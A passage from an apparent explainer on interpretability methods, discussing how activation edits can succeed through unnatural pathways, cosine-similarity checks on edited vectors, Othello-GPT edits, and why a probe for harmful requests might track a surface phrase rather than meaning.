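| Natural B: $(0,0,1,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: $(0,0,1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the edit: $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |

The edit seems to succeed, but only because it activates $u_3$, which no natural vector activates. An experimenter who looked only at the output would draw the wrong conclusion about how the network recognizes A. In other cases, moving a vector outside its normal range is harmless because the vector changes only in directions that the later layers ignore. An edit can also appear harmless in the contexts tested but alter the output in others.

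Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training edits to stay close to natural vectors, but they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out hidden pathways. They also had no general method for telling harmful cases from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that such a method is hard to find because nobody knows which edits in a real network succeed for the right reason.

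Some researchers check how far their edits move the vectors. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), edited vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Natural vectors at the same positions typically had cosines of 0.997 to 1 with each other, so they evidently share a large component. As with Mamba's final states, the cosine may therefore barely reflect the differences that matter. The edits also moved the vectors by similar amounts at several positions but had the effect at only one, which is a more convincing check.

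It seems unlikely that the Othello edits worked through a hidden pathway, because the output was so specific, though it is possible, especially on boards that no game can reach. In the example with three units, any stray activation produces "A", whereas Othello-GPT had to get nearly all the legal moves of the altered board right. An edit that only switches a model between "yes" and "no" is much weaker evidence.

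Even a clean edit doesn't show that a direction represents meaning. Suppose a probe for harmful requests has learned to detect "How to make a", and that this phrase by itself makes the model more likely to refuse. Adding the probe's direction would then lead to more refusals, just as it would if the direction represented harm. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to check whether the direction is active for harmful requests without the phrase, and inactive for harmless requests with it, such as "How to make a cake".
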